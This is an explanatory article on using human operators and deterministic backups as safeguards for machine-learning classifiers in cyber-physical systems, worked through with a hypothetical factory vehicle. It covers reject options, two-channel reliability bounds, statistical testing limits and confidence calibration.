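# Human operators and deterministic backups as safeguards for machine-learning classifiers in cyber-physical systems

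## What does it mean to back up a classifier?

A machine-learning classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a camera image, to a category by rules it has learned from examples. Engineers use classifiers where they cannot write the rules themselves. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual example of detecting people in camera images, which is difficult to specify by hand but which a neural network can learn to do well from vast amounts of data. Some of the classifier's answers will still be wrong, and in a vehicle, a chemical plant or a surgical robot, a wrong answer can injure someone. Engineers therefore add a backstop that takes over when the classifier is unreliable. The backstop may be a human operator or a deterministic backup, which is a component that does not learn, whose fixed behaviour engineers can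 analyse, and which can bring the system to a safe state or keep it there.

Vehicles, plants and robots of this sort are cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and act on physical processes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adds that their functions are time-sensitive and that they run in a closed loop, in which the system measures its surroundings, acts on them, and so changes what it measures next. Both points matter for backstops, because a correct answer that arrives late is useless and a wrong one has physical consequences before anybody can review it. In the framework, a person may control the system, share control of it, or be the object that it measures and acts on. In a factory, the operator in the control room and the worker crossing the aisle therefore both count as part of the system.

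In a cyber-physical system with a camera, the classifier turns each image into a label, a controller turns the label into a command, and an actuator, such as a motor or brake, carries out the command. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide such a system into a perception subsystem, which includes the classifier, and an action subsystem that follows it. The controller receives only the label, so if the label is wrong, even a controller that works perfectly can still cause a collision.

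Conventional software has the same weakness. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, mention an accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. Airbus builds its flight-control systems with diverse software so that one design can back up another, but the accident arose from a poor algorithm for filtering spikes out of angle-of-attack readings, and that algorithm had no diverse backup. Duplicating the stages after perception does little good if they all depend on a single interpretation of the sensor data.

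### A factory vehicle

A hypothetical driverless vehicle carries pallets at 2 metres per second through a factory hall where people also walk. All numbers in this example are illustrative. A forward-facing camera feeds a classifier that outputs either "person" or "no person". The controller brakes when the label is "person" and holds the vehicle's speed when it is "no person".

The deterministic backup is a laser scanner at the front of the vehicle, which measures the distance to the nearest object. If an object is within 3 metres, a hard-wired circuit cuts drive power, spring-loaded brakes close, and the vehicle stops within 1.5 metres. The scanner does not distinguish a person from a pallet. The human backup is a remote operator, who can look at the camera image, supply the label that the classifier could not, or stop the vehicle. The operator needs about 8 seconds from alert to decision.

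A safe state is a condition in which the hazard is absent and the system can remain. For the factory vehicle, this means standing still with the power off, out of the way of other traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a halted train. Some machines cannot reach a safe state so easily. An aircraft in flight cannot just stop. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, considers a robot carrying a mug. One possible fallback is to set the mug down on a support, but this requires a suitable surface and a feasible way of reaching it. The survey adds that stopping safely does not complete the task. Somebody must still check that the area is clear and the load is stable before work resumes.

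A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act. For the vehicle, this is each time a person is in its path. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the safety function fails on a randomly chosen demand. Suppose people get in the vehicle's way fifty times a day, and one time in a thousand the classifier's label is "no person" until it is too late to brake. The classifier's pfd is then 0.001, and with no backstop the vehicle would fail to brake in time for someone about once every twenty days.

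The pfd differs from accuracy. Most of the camera's images show an empty aisle, so a classifier that always returned "no person" would be right about nearly every image and still have a pfd of 1. False alarms don't affect the pfd, but they waste the factory's time and are a constant temptation to make the system less cautious.

### Safe fail

Safety engineers used backups long before anyone trained a classifier. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) applied the idea to machine learning using four strategies, which they credit to Möller and Hansson's 2008 work on engineering safety.

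- Inherently safe design removes the hazard instead of controlling it, as when the builder of an airship does without hydrogen. Varshney and Alemzadeh's counterpart in machine learning is a model that people can interpret, or one that uses only features with a causal link to the outcome.
- Safety reserves make a system stronger than its expected load requires. For a classifier this means training against the worst plausible mismatch between the training data and the data met in operation.
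- Under safe fail, a system remains safe when it fails in its intended operation. Electrical fuses, the dead man's switch on a train and the safety valve on a boiler all work this way.
- Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training and posted warnings.

The factory could combine all of these measures by fencing people out of the aisle, running the vehicle more slowly than its brakes require, fitting the scanner, and training the staff.

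Backups fall mainly under safe fail. Varshney and Alemzadeh's version for machine learning is the reject option, in which the classifier gives no answer when its confidence is low. They write that a human operator then typically examines the case and labels it by hand. One of their own projects, predicting which IBM employees would resign within six months, was well suited to this arrangement. The data might contain one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion, with no similar employees to learn from. A person could review that employee's file, and there was plenty of time to do it.

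They say manual intervention suits only applications with sufficiently long time scales. At the scale of milliseconds, only something like a dead man's switch, which stops operations in a reasonable manner, will work. The factory vehicle falls between these cases. It travels 16 metres in the 8 seconds the operator needs, so a simpler automatic action must first slow or stop it. The operator then has time to decide whether the shape in the aisle is a person or a coat on a hook.

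*Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (Gu and Easwaran, 2019) applies the idea to cyber-physical systems (CPS). When a model has low confidence in a prediction, it selects the reject option and the system applies a backup solution, such as a traditional controller or a human operator. This differs from the resignation case because the backup may never produce a label. An operator who examines a rejected image supplies the missing label, but a traditional controller can replace the action instead, for example by braking for an object without identifying it. This approach depends on whether the model's confidence is low when it is wrong, which is a hard problem.

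Schneider and colleagues write that because engineers have neither a complete specification of the learned component nor adequate means to analyse it, the safety concept typically takes safety responsibility away from it and relies on a last layer of defence, which may be very simple. Ideally, the outer layers, including the classifier, should be good enough that the last layer never has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention has been moving the other way, from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". Their preference for safe use is easy to understand in the case of the factory vehicle, because its owner needs to know how often it will hit people, and the classifier's error rate determines that only if nothing else can stop the vehicle.

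### Three ways to connect a backstop

Most backstops need a monitor, a component that determines, while the system runs, whether control passes to the backstop. A guard is a monitor together with the corrective action it triggers. The distinction matters because, as *Physical AI* puts it, detection alone cannot prevent harm. For example, a warning light doesn't protect anyone if the control room is empty.

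In a referral arrangement, the backstop takes the cases that the classifier rejects. The vehicle's classifier returns "person" or "no person" when its confidence is high enough; otherwise the vehicle slows to a halt and the image goes to the operator. This reduces the operator's work to the doubtful cases. Its weakness is that the classifier's own output selects those cases. If the classifier confidently labels a crouching worker "no person", the operator never receives the image and cannot correct the error, however skilled they are.

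In an override arrangement, the classifier always answers, but the backstop can overrule it. A fixed rule on the vehicle might compare the commanded speed with the free distance that the scanner measures, and substitute a lower speed whenever the vehicle could not stop in time. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a geofence, which intervenes when the system is about to leave its permitted area. Littlewood and Rushby analyse a similar design, one of several recommended for commercial aircraft, in which a simple channel monitors a complex one and triggers fault recovery when the complex channel violates a safety property. A person who is watching can also override the classifier by pressing a remote stop button. An override can catch errors that the classifier makes with high confidence, because it does not rely on the classifier to report low confidence, but it can catch only the errors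 that its own rule and sensors cover.

In a parallel arrangement, both channels respond to every demand and either can stop the system. The factory scanner, wired directly to the drive power, works this way. Littlewood and Rushby's main example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly claim that it is completely correct, and had to achieve a pfd no worse than 0.001. The secondary system is hard-wired, much simpler, and does not depend on software. Because either system can shut down the reactor, the design doesn't need a monitor to select between them, which would be another component that could fail.

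A parallel channel can cause unnecessary stops. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish failures of omission, in which the system does not act when it should, from failures of commission, in which it acts when it should not. A second channel that can stop the system makes omissions rarer but may make commissions more frequent. On the factory vehicle, for example, a sheet of plastic drifting past the scanner halts a delivery even though the camera classifier has correctly returned "no person".

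Engineers can combine these arrangements. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for road vehicles that resembles the factory example but has more layers. Several learned perception models run side by side, and a voter excludes any model whose output differs too much from the others'. A separate monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the vehicle switches to a non-learning method that groups laser measurements into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. The design also includes an emergency stop, and a remote operator handles problems the vehicle cannot resolve. Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on real vehicles. Unlike the factory scanner, this fallback has to classify objects, and a fixed rule can also get that wrong.

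### Four kinds of assurance

Adding a backstop does not by itself justify trusting the resulting system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. For a backstop, it is more useful to define assurance narrowly, as justified confidence that a stated kind of failure will not occur, or will occur no more often than a stated rate. An assurance case sets out the argument and evidence for such a claim. There are four kinds of grounds for this confidence, and they are easy to confuse because people describe all of them with words like "safe" and "guaranteed".

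A conditional guarantee is a proof that the system stays safe as long as listed assumptions hold. An engineer can prove that the factory vehicle stops short of a person who is standing still, assuming that the scanner registers the person at 3 metres and that the brakes perform as specified. Oil on the floor breaks the assumption about the brakes, so the proof no longer applies. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts with a conditional guarantee for a controller that preserves a safety condition if perception is perfect. It then examines how to correct the output of fallible perception so that the condition still holds.

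A failure bound is a justified upper limit on the probability that the whole system fails. Littlewood and Rushby derive one for parallel channels. If the complex channel fails on a demand with probability $p_A$, and the simple channel has probability $p_B$ of containing any fault that could ever make it fail, the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most $p_A \times p_B$. With 0.001 for the camera channel's pfd and 0.01 for the chance that the scanner channel contains such a fault, the bound is 0.00001. The bound uses this chance instead of the scanner channel's pfd because multiplying the two pfds would assume that the channels fail independently, and experiments with diverse software have shown that engineers cannot count on that.

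An error-rate guarantee is a statistical limit on how often the classifier errs, valid if future inputs resemble the calibration data. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses one in a system that guides aircraft along taxiways. The perception component returns a set of estimates of the aircraft's state instead of a single estimate. The set contains the true state with a user-chosen probability, and the system permits an action only if it is acceptable for every state in the set. The factory vehicle would brake if its set contained both "person" and "no person". The guarantee limits perception errors, but it does not establish how often those errors lead to injury.

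Procedural assurance is confidence based on a responsible person and a defined procedure, without a measured failure rate. In Aslam and colleagues' design, an alert transfers control and responsibility for safety to the remote operator, and both return to the vehicle only when the operator confirms that the problem is resolved. The factory's owner could adopt the same rule and would then know who has to act and what to do, but would not know how often the operator misreads the image or answers too late.

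## Why not make the classifier itself good enough?

A backstop costs money and sometimes stops a vehicle unnecessarily, so the factory's owner might prefer to spend the money on a better classifier instead of the scanner. That classifier might be good enough, but the owner would also have to show that it is, and at the failure rates safety engineers usually ask for, nobody can show this by testing alone.

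### How much testing would it take?

Suppose engineers run a system for $n$ hours and it never fails. If they know nothing else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another $n$ hours without failure at about 50–50. The figure follows from Bayes' theorem if the engineers start out treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $k$ trials without a failure, the probability that the next $m$ trials also pass without one is then

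$$\frac{k+1}{k+m+1}.$$

With $m = k$ this is close to one half. With $m = 10k$ it is about 1 in 11.

Certification rules for airliners require that no catastrophic failure condition be anticipated during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. That life is 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be no worse than about one in a billion hours. To have even a 50–50 expectation that a system will run for a billion hours without failing, testers need about a billion hours of failure-free testing, or some 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Self-driving cars may need a similarly low failure rate. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby think it plausible that the target for self-driving cars should be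 100 or even 1,000 times better. At 30 miles per hour, a hundredfold improvement would mean about three fatal accidents per billion hours.

The factory vehicle needs less. A common standard of proof is 95% confidence, which means that engineers run enough demands that, if the pfd were $p$ or worse, they would have at most a 5% chance of seeing no failure. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $n \approx 3/p$ demands, all without failure. At fifty demands a day, the vehicle's numbers are as follows.

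| Pfd to demonstrate | Failure-free demands needed | Time needed | Average time between failures at that pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 60 days | 20 days |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 1.6 years | 200 days |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 16 years | 5.5 years |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 164 years | 55 years |

The test in the first row is feasible, but the factory could not use a vehicle that fails to brake for someone every twenty days. The failure rate in the last row begins to look tolerable, but that test would take longer than the factory building is likely to last.

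Engineers could gather evidence faster by pushing a dummy into the aisle every minute, or by pooling the records of a thousand identical vehicles. But the arithmetic holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the situations the vehicle will meet in use, and a dummy on a pole does not represent people well. Pooled records avoid that problem, but something has to protect the people in all those aisles while the evidence is collected. Bloomfield and Rushby add that somebody must judge every test correctly, and for these reasons they consider even 0.001 a demanding target. They also warn that the usual benchmarks for AI systems are not statistically valid tests.

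### Confidence from outside the test

Airliners are certified, and their safety record supports the certification. Engineers reach the confidence this requires by examining how the software works as well as testing it. The examination gives them reason to believe that the software has few or no faults, which makes a test record much stronger evidence of safety.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a method for combining the two. An assessor states only as much prior belief as the evidence supports, for example 95% confidence that the software has no faults. Many probability distributions fit this statement, because it leaves open how bad the software is if it does have faults. CBI uses whichever of them gives the least favourable answer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem in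 general form. In a simple case that Strigini and Povyakalo studied in 2013, the assessor has confidence $c$ that there are no faults and has seen $k$ hours without failure. The chance of another $m$ such hours is then at least the minimum, over $x$, of

$$\frac{c+(1-c)(1-x)^{k+m}}{c+(1-c)(1-x)^{k}},$$

where $x$ is the failure probability per hour that a faulty system would have.

Setting $c = 0.95$ and $m = 10k$ gives a minimum of about 0.96, compared with 0.09 for an assessor with no prior knowledge. The least favourable $x$ is roughly one failure in every $4k$ hours, because a fault that causes failures at this rate can go undetected in the test but is likely to show up soon afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this gain when they write that $n$ hours without failure make another $10n$ likely. However, most of the 0.96 comes from the assessor's initial 0.95, so the result depends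 on how well that number is justified.

Even with a tenfold gain, a billion hours remains out of reach, so engineers build confidence in stages. A new aircraft type enters service in small numbers, so confidence in the first 100,000 hours may be enough for the first year, and that takes 10,000 hours of testing. The first year's record then supports a claim about the second, and so on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, accepts this approach when there is justified confidence at the start, but objects when it rests on tests and accumulated experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the earliest users carry more risk than later ones, but think this is acceptable as long as the initial risk is tolerable.

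Without a strong prior, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires even more evidence. Salako and Muhammad ask how many failure-free demands would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602. If the assessor commits to only a rough outline of that prior, CBI requires between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the outline.

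Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show that an assessor's prior confidence can reduce or increase the testing required. In a classical test, an automated vehicle must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as American drivers were in 2013. Under CBI, an assessor who was already 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than those drivers needs 69 million miles, while an assessor with only 10% confidence needs 476 million. Zhao and colleagues suggest that putting simple, non-learning safety channels behind the learned driving system could justify the 90% confidence, because engineers can verify those channels by conventional methods.

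A learned component can rarely supply such a prior by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to engineers' limited control over what a network learns and their limited ability to inspect it afterwards. Salako and Muhammad (2026) go further in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider a classifier inside a vehicle's safety monitor, which either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes, and their prior assumes that the classifier's error rate cannot be lower than some small positive number.

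A single error can then undo the assessment. Suppose the monitor has run long enough without error to give the assessor 95% confidence, and then raises one false alarm. If the assessor has set a minimum only for the total error rate, a good classifier under the least favourable prior may be one that occasionally misses hazards but never raises false alarms. The false alarm rules out that classifier, so the assessor's confidence drops to zero and no later run of successes restores it. Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify a separate minimum for each type of error. An assessor whose log doesn't record the type of error also keeps some confidence, which is why Salako and Muhammad warn that sparse data can lead even cautious assessors to make dangerously optimistic claims.

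Successive trials may also depend on one another. Two camera frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, so a thousand correct frames may amount to one correct encounter. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies CBI to dependent trials and shows that, under some prior beliefs, more failure-free trials eventually reduce confidence in the claimed failure rate. This happens because a system that is not quite good enough could also produce a long run of successes if they tend to come in streaks.

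### What is special about classifiers

Engineers verify flight software by comparing it with a specification, but they have no complete specification of what counts as a person in a camera image. A worker crouching behind a pallet is a person, and so is one carrying a sheet of cardboard that hides everything above the knees, while a coat on a hook is not. Engineers can collect more examples like these, but they cannot turn them into a rule that defines a person in terms of pixels.

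They cannot read the rule out of the trained network either. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network gives the right answers on its examples. Researchers have begun to link clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge this to be some way from the understanding needed for assurance. That leaves the hope that a network that works on its training examples will also work on similar ones.

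A classifier is hardest to make good enough for inputs unlike its training data. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched repeatedly between labelling her a vehicle and "other", then labelled her a bicycle, "unknown", and finally a bicycle again. It never settled on a predicted path for her, and none of the labels that Bloomfield and Rushby list was "pedestrian". They note that the car combined its sensors in a particularly poor way and that newer designs do better, but nobody yet knows how to provide assurance for the newer designs. A developer also can't expect to cover every strange case by collecting more data, because the distribution of such cases seems to have a fat tail, so new ones keep turning up however many have been collected.

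In published tests, even the best pedestrian detectors of their time made errors. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper cites an evaluation of 16 detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors, and a benchmark with street scenes from 27 cities, on which strong networks still missed some pedestrians. Both studies are old and today's detectors should do better, so neither gives a current error rate. Salako and Muhammad add that anyone who applies such a result to another classifier has to argue that the task, sensors, decision threshold and operating conditions are similar.

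Conditions can change a classifier's pfd even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose the factory's classifier misses 1 in 2,000 people who are standing and 1 in 50 who are crouching. If 2.5% of the people in its path are crouching, its pfd is about 0.001. During the annual stocktaking, 10% are crouching, and the pfd rises to nearly 0.0025. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines the same problem on the road, treating autumn and winter as one context and spring and summer as another. The roads are the same in both, but safety-relevant situations occur with different frequencies. To reuse evidence from one context in the other, the assessor has to state how confident they are that the second is at least as safe as the first.

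Even slight doubt about whether a vehicle will be as safe in a new city can add millions of miles of testing. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a vehicle has completed the 69 million miles required in one city, and the company wants to deploy it in another. If the assessor is certain that the vehicle will be no less safe there, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million, more than was required in the first city.

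Very small changes to an input can also change the classifier's label. In an adversarial example, someone deliberately alters an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the classifier's answer completely. Researchers have made masks that cause a given classifier to mislabel any image they are laid over, and small stickers that cause classifiers to misread real traffic signs. Few factories need to worry about such attacks, but the examples still matter there because a classifier that labels one image correctly may mislabel an almost identical one.

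### Two views of what to do about it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a "dependability" perspective, which they hold, from a "trustworthiness" perspective. Most projects fall between the two, depending on how much their assurance case relies on the learned component.

Engineers who take the dependability view prefer "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". When they argue that a system is safe, they give little or no credit to the learned component and rely on the components around it. The classifier may be excellent, but the safety claim must hold even if the classifier is much worse than its makers believe.

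Supporters of the trustworthiness view want assurance of the learned component itself. Several groups working on autonomous systems propose starting from the hazards, as in conventional engineering, and collecting enough training data of sufficient quality to cover each one. Robustness methods address adversarial examples, and the strongest guarantee that no change smaller than a stated size will alter an input's label. In formal verification, a program called a solver searches an entire region of possible inputs for one on which the network violates a stated property. It either finds such an input or proves that none exists. The proof covers every input in the region, which testing cannot do.

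These supporters also argue, on practical grounds, that a backstop that does not learn is often crude. A scanner that stops for everything is acceptable in the factory, but a car that brakes hard for every cardboard box endangers the traffic behind it. With better perception, the car would detect real dangers earlier and respond to them more gently. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this argument and concede that road vehicles need some of both approaches, since a guard may itself depend on learned perception.

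Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that formal methods can verify low-dimensional networks, those with few inputs, but not networks of the size and complexity that driving requires. In their report, revised in June 2025, they similarly conclude that robustness can be guaranteed for relatively simple systems, but not for the object detector of a self-driving car. The closest they come to citing a success in perception is the verification of some properties of lane detection, which they point out can also be done without machine learning. These are critics' assessments, and Reluplex, the verification tool cited in the 2024 paper, dates from 2017, so the assessments are a poor guide to how large a network today's tools can handle.

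Other objections from the dependability view do not depend on size. A classifier can be robust and still wrong, for example if it labels a crouching worker "no person" and keeps that label under every slight change to the image. Training sets are so large that developers often have another AI system label them, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not regard such labels as high-quality data. The most serious objection is that nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, the property that matters in the factory, so even a solver that could handle a billion weights could not prove it.

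This last objection seems right for "person", but some classifiers have tasks simple enough to specify fairly well. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves suggest that the methods of the trustworthiness view might give adequate assurance for a component that only has to recognise whether a car is on a highway or in city traffic. CBI can also use evidence about the learned part. Zhao and colleagues would let the results of automated testing and formal verification of a neural network, where they exist, contribute to the assessor's prior. The more confidence these results justify, the less testing would be needed.

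### Which failure rates need a backstop?

Much of the disagreement depends on the failure rate that must be demonstrated. Bloomfield and Rushby call assurance weak at about 10<sup>-3</sup>, modest at 10<sup>-6</sup> and strong at 10<sup>-9</sup>.

Testing alone can show that a classifier's probability of failure is around 10<sup>-3</sup> per demand. This takes a few thousand representative demands without a failure, or fewer with a strong prior. If the same factory uses a camera to sort parcels and one in a thousand goes to the wrong shelf, the classifier needs no backstop. The evidence holds only for the conditions of the test, so the owner would have to repeat the test after retraining the classifier or moving the camera.

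Airliners, and probably self-driving cars, require failure rates of about 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour. Testing cannot feasibly demonstrate a rate that low, and learned components lack the kind of prior knowledge that could make up for the missing evidence. Some other part of the system therefore has to provide the assurance. This is true even if the classifier fails only once in a billion hours, because its owner could not show that it does.

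In the range between them, at 10<sup>-4</sup> or 10<sup>-5</sup>, a large fleet could gather the evidence within months if demands are frequent and nobody gets hurt during the test. A machine that works among people usually needs a backstop to meet the second condition, and the owner would then need a reason to remove it afterwards. The factory vehicle needs a pfd near 10<sup>-6</sup> and is better off keeping the scanner. Sixty days of testing can establish a pfd of 0.001 for the camera channel, and under the two-channel bound the scanner has to contribute only the remaining factor of a thousand.

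## How does the system know when to hand over?

The factory's scanner acts whenever an object comes within 3 metres, whatever label the classifier has given. The remote operator cannot look at every image, so the system has to select which ones to send. The usual method is the reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers were already studying it in 1970.

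### A score and a threshold

For each image, the classifier produces a label and a confidence score. In a neural network, the score usually comes from a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs into a positive number for each label, with all the numbers adding up to 1. The classifier picks the label with the largest number and uses that number as the score. Engineers choose a threshold $t$. If the score is at least $t$, the system uses the label. Otherwise, it hands the case over.

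Two quantities describe the result. Write $h(x)$ for the classifier's label, $y$ for the true one and $s(x)$ for the score. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = P\big(s(x) \ge t\big), \qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = P\big(h(x) \ne y \,\big|\, s(x) \ge t\big).$$

Suppose a classifier misses 100 of 10,000 encounters in which a person is in the vehicle's path. This is ten times the miss rate assumed earlier, to keep the numbers readable. A certain threshold refers 800 of the encounters, including 70 of the misses.

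| | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers | 9,200 | 30 | 0.33% |
| Operator receives | 800 | 70 | 8.75% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Coverage is 92% and selective risk is 30/9,200, or 0.33%. The score picks out misses better than chance, since 800 encounters picked at random would contain only about 8.

An operator who never errs and always answers in time would correct all 70 referred misses. The other 30 would remain, because any backstop that waits for a referral cannot act on them. At this threshold, the classifier and operator together cannot achieve a pfd below 0.003. At fifty encounters a day, that is about one failure to brake per week.

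The owner could raise the threshold. Suppose the system then refers 2,500 encounters, including 85 misses. Coverage drops to 75% and selective risk to 0.2%. The original 800 referrals contained one miss in 11, but the additional 1,700 contain one in 113, so each further improvement takes more of the operator's time. Some images of an empty aisle also get low scores, which adds to the operator's load.

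Raising the threshold lowers selective risk only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones. The definitions don't guarantee this, and everything that follows depends on how far it is true.

### What a referral should cost

C. K. Chow gave the standard rule for setting the threshold in 1970: refer a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a referral. Let $\eta_y(x)$ be the probability that the true label is $y$, given the image $x$. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, the best available label has an expected cost of $1 - \max_y \eta_y(x)$. A referral costs $c$. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) accordingly writes Chow's rule as: refer if

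$$\max_y \eta_y(x) \le 1 - c.$$

No other rule has a lower average loss, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still uses this rule to define optimal rejection.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers the case of two labels with $c = 0.2$. In the factory, this means the classifier should answer "person" if the probability of a person is above 0.8, answer "no person" if it is below 0.2, and refer everything in between. The classifier only has to be right about which side of each threshold the probability falls on, so it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

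This is hard when one kind of error is much worse than the other. In the factory, a needless stop wastes a minute, while a miss can injure someone. Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a referral, and count a referral as a loss of 1. If the probability of a person is $p$, answering "no person" has an expected loss of $10{,}000\,p$, so the classifier should give that answer only when $p$ is below 0.0001. It must then distinguish images with a one in ten thousand chance of containing a person from those with a one in a thousand chance. To confirm with 95% confidence that it can, engineers would need about 30,000 images that fall below the threshold, none of which contains a person, by the same arithmetic as in failure-free testing.

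Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule does not perform well when the estimates contain significant errors and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Another remedy is to ignore the probabilities and choose the two thresholds that give the lowest total cost on labelled examples. *Abstaining Classification* reports that this method is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory and has done better on real data. It still requires labelled examples that resemble what the vehicle will encounter.

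### Far from the training data

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to refer a case. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs that the classifier cannot tell apart, such as a coat on a hook and a person standing still, which can produce nearly the same pixels in poor light. More training data may not help with these. Novelty rejection is for inputs that differ too much from anything in the training data, such as a worker in a reflective suit when no training image showed one.

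A confidence score is a reasonable guide to ambiguity. Classifiers are least confident near the decision boundary, the surface in the input space where the predicted label changes. Where there is plenty of data, the boundary runs through the region where examples of both classes overlap. Where there is no data, Varshney and Alemzadeh explain, the position of the boundary may depend entirely on assumptions built into the learning method. Distance from the boundary then means very little. An input can lie far from it, and so get a high score, only because nothing in training caused the boundary to pass nearby.

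Gu and Easwaran demonstrate this with a mobile robot that follows the walls of a room. Their classifier uses readings from a front and a left sensor to predict whether the robot is turning sharply to the right. The training examples cover only a small part of the possible readings. The classifier's accuracy is almost 100% on those examples but 66% on test examples from outside that part, and its confidence stays very high in regions where it had no training data. A threshold on that confidence would therefore miss many of the errors.

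They address this by measuring how much training data surrounds an input, separately from the classifier's confidence. They imagine a second set of points spread evenly over the whole range of possible inputs and grow a decision tree to separate the real examples from the imaginary ones. Each branch of the tree cuts a region in two at some value of one feature, such as a front-sensor reading, and the algorithm looks for cuts that concentrate real examples on one side and imaginary points on the other. It doesn't have to generate the imaginary points, because they are evenly spread and so their number on each side of a cut is proportional to the length of that side. The algorithm stops cutting a region once the real examples in it are spread roughly evenly, leaving a set of boxes, some dense with training data and some nearly empty.

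Each box $R$ then gets a score

$$S(R) = \sum_i f_i \, \frac{n_R}{n_R + \ell_i N/d},$$

where $n_R$ is the number of training examples in the box, $\ell_i$ is the fraction of feature $i$'s full range that the box spans, $f_i$ is that feature's importance, $N$ is the total number of training examples and $d$ is the number of features. With 1,000 examples and two features that each have importance 0.5, a box that holds 400 examples and spans a tenth of each range scores 0.89. A box that holds 5 examples and spans half of each range scores 0.02. The system accepts a label only if both the classifier's confidence and the score of the box exceed their thresholds.

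Gu and Easwaran tested this with three types of classifier, which chose the robot's manoeuvre from all 24 of its sensors and diagnosed breast cancer from 30 measurements. Among the cases that the classifier answered confidently, they compared accuracy in high-scoring and low-scoring boxes. Most differences were small, and in two of the 36 comparisons accuracy was slightly higher in the low-scoring boxes. For a neural network on the robot data, with thresholds of 0.95 for confidence and 0.6 for the box, accuracy was 95.1% in the high-scoring boxes and 94.2% in the others. The largest difference was for a neural network on the cancer data, with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2, where accuracy was 91.6% in the high-scoring boxes and 82.1% in the others.

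These figures probably understate the method's value, because the test cases were drawn at random from the same data as the training cases, and few can have been truly unfamiliar. Gu and Easwaran mapped the scores for the robot whose accuracy fell to 66% and found that most of the space scored very low, but they do not report how many of its errors a threshold would have caught. The method suits tables with a modest number of columns, so the factory would first have to pass a camera image through a network that extracts meaningful features. The score is also only a rule of thumb, so an owner who sets the threshold at 0.6 does not know what error rate to expect.

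### Calibration, ensembles and unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to correct the confidence scores. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, note that softmax scores are often too high. The best-known correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before the softmax step. Engineers fit that number on examples held back from training.

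When there are only two labels, temperature scaling changes the scores but not their order, so the 30 confident misses still rank above thousands of correct answers. Scaling does let the owner read the threshold as a probability, which Chow's rule requires, but only if the held-back examples resemble the cases met in use. Boursinos and Koutsoukos cite research showing that calibration is not guaranteed once the data shift, and experiments in which scaled scores were less well calibrated than earlier reports had claimed.

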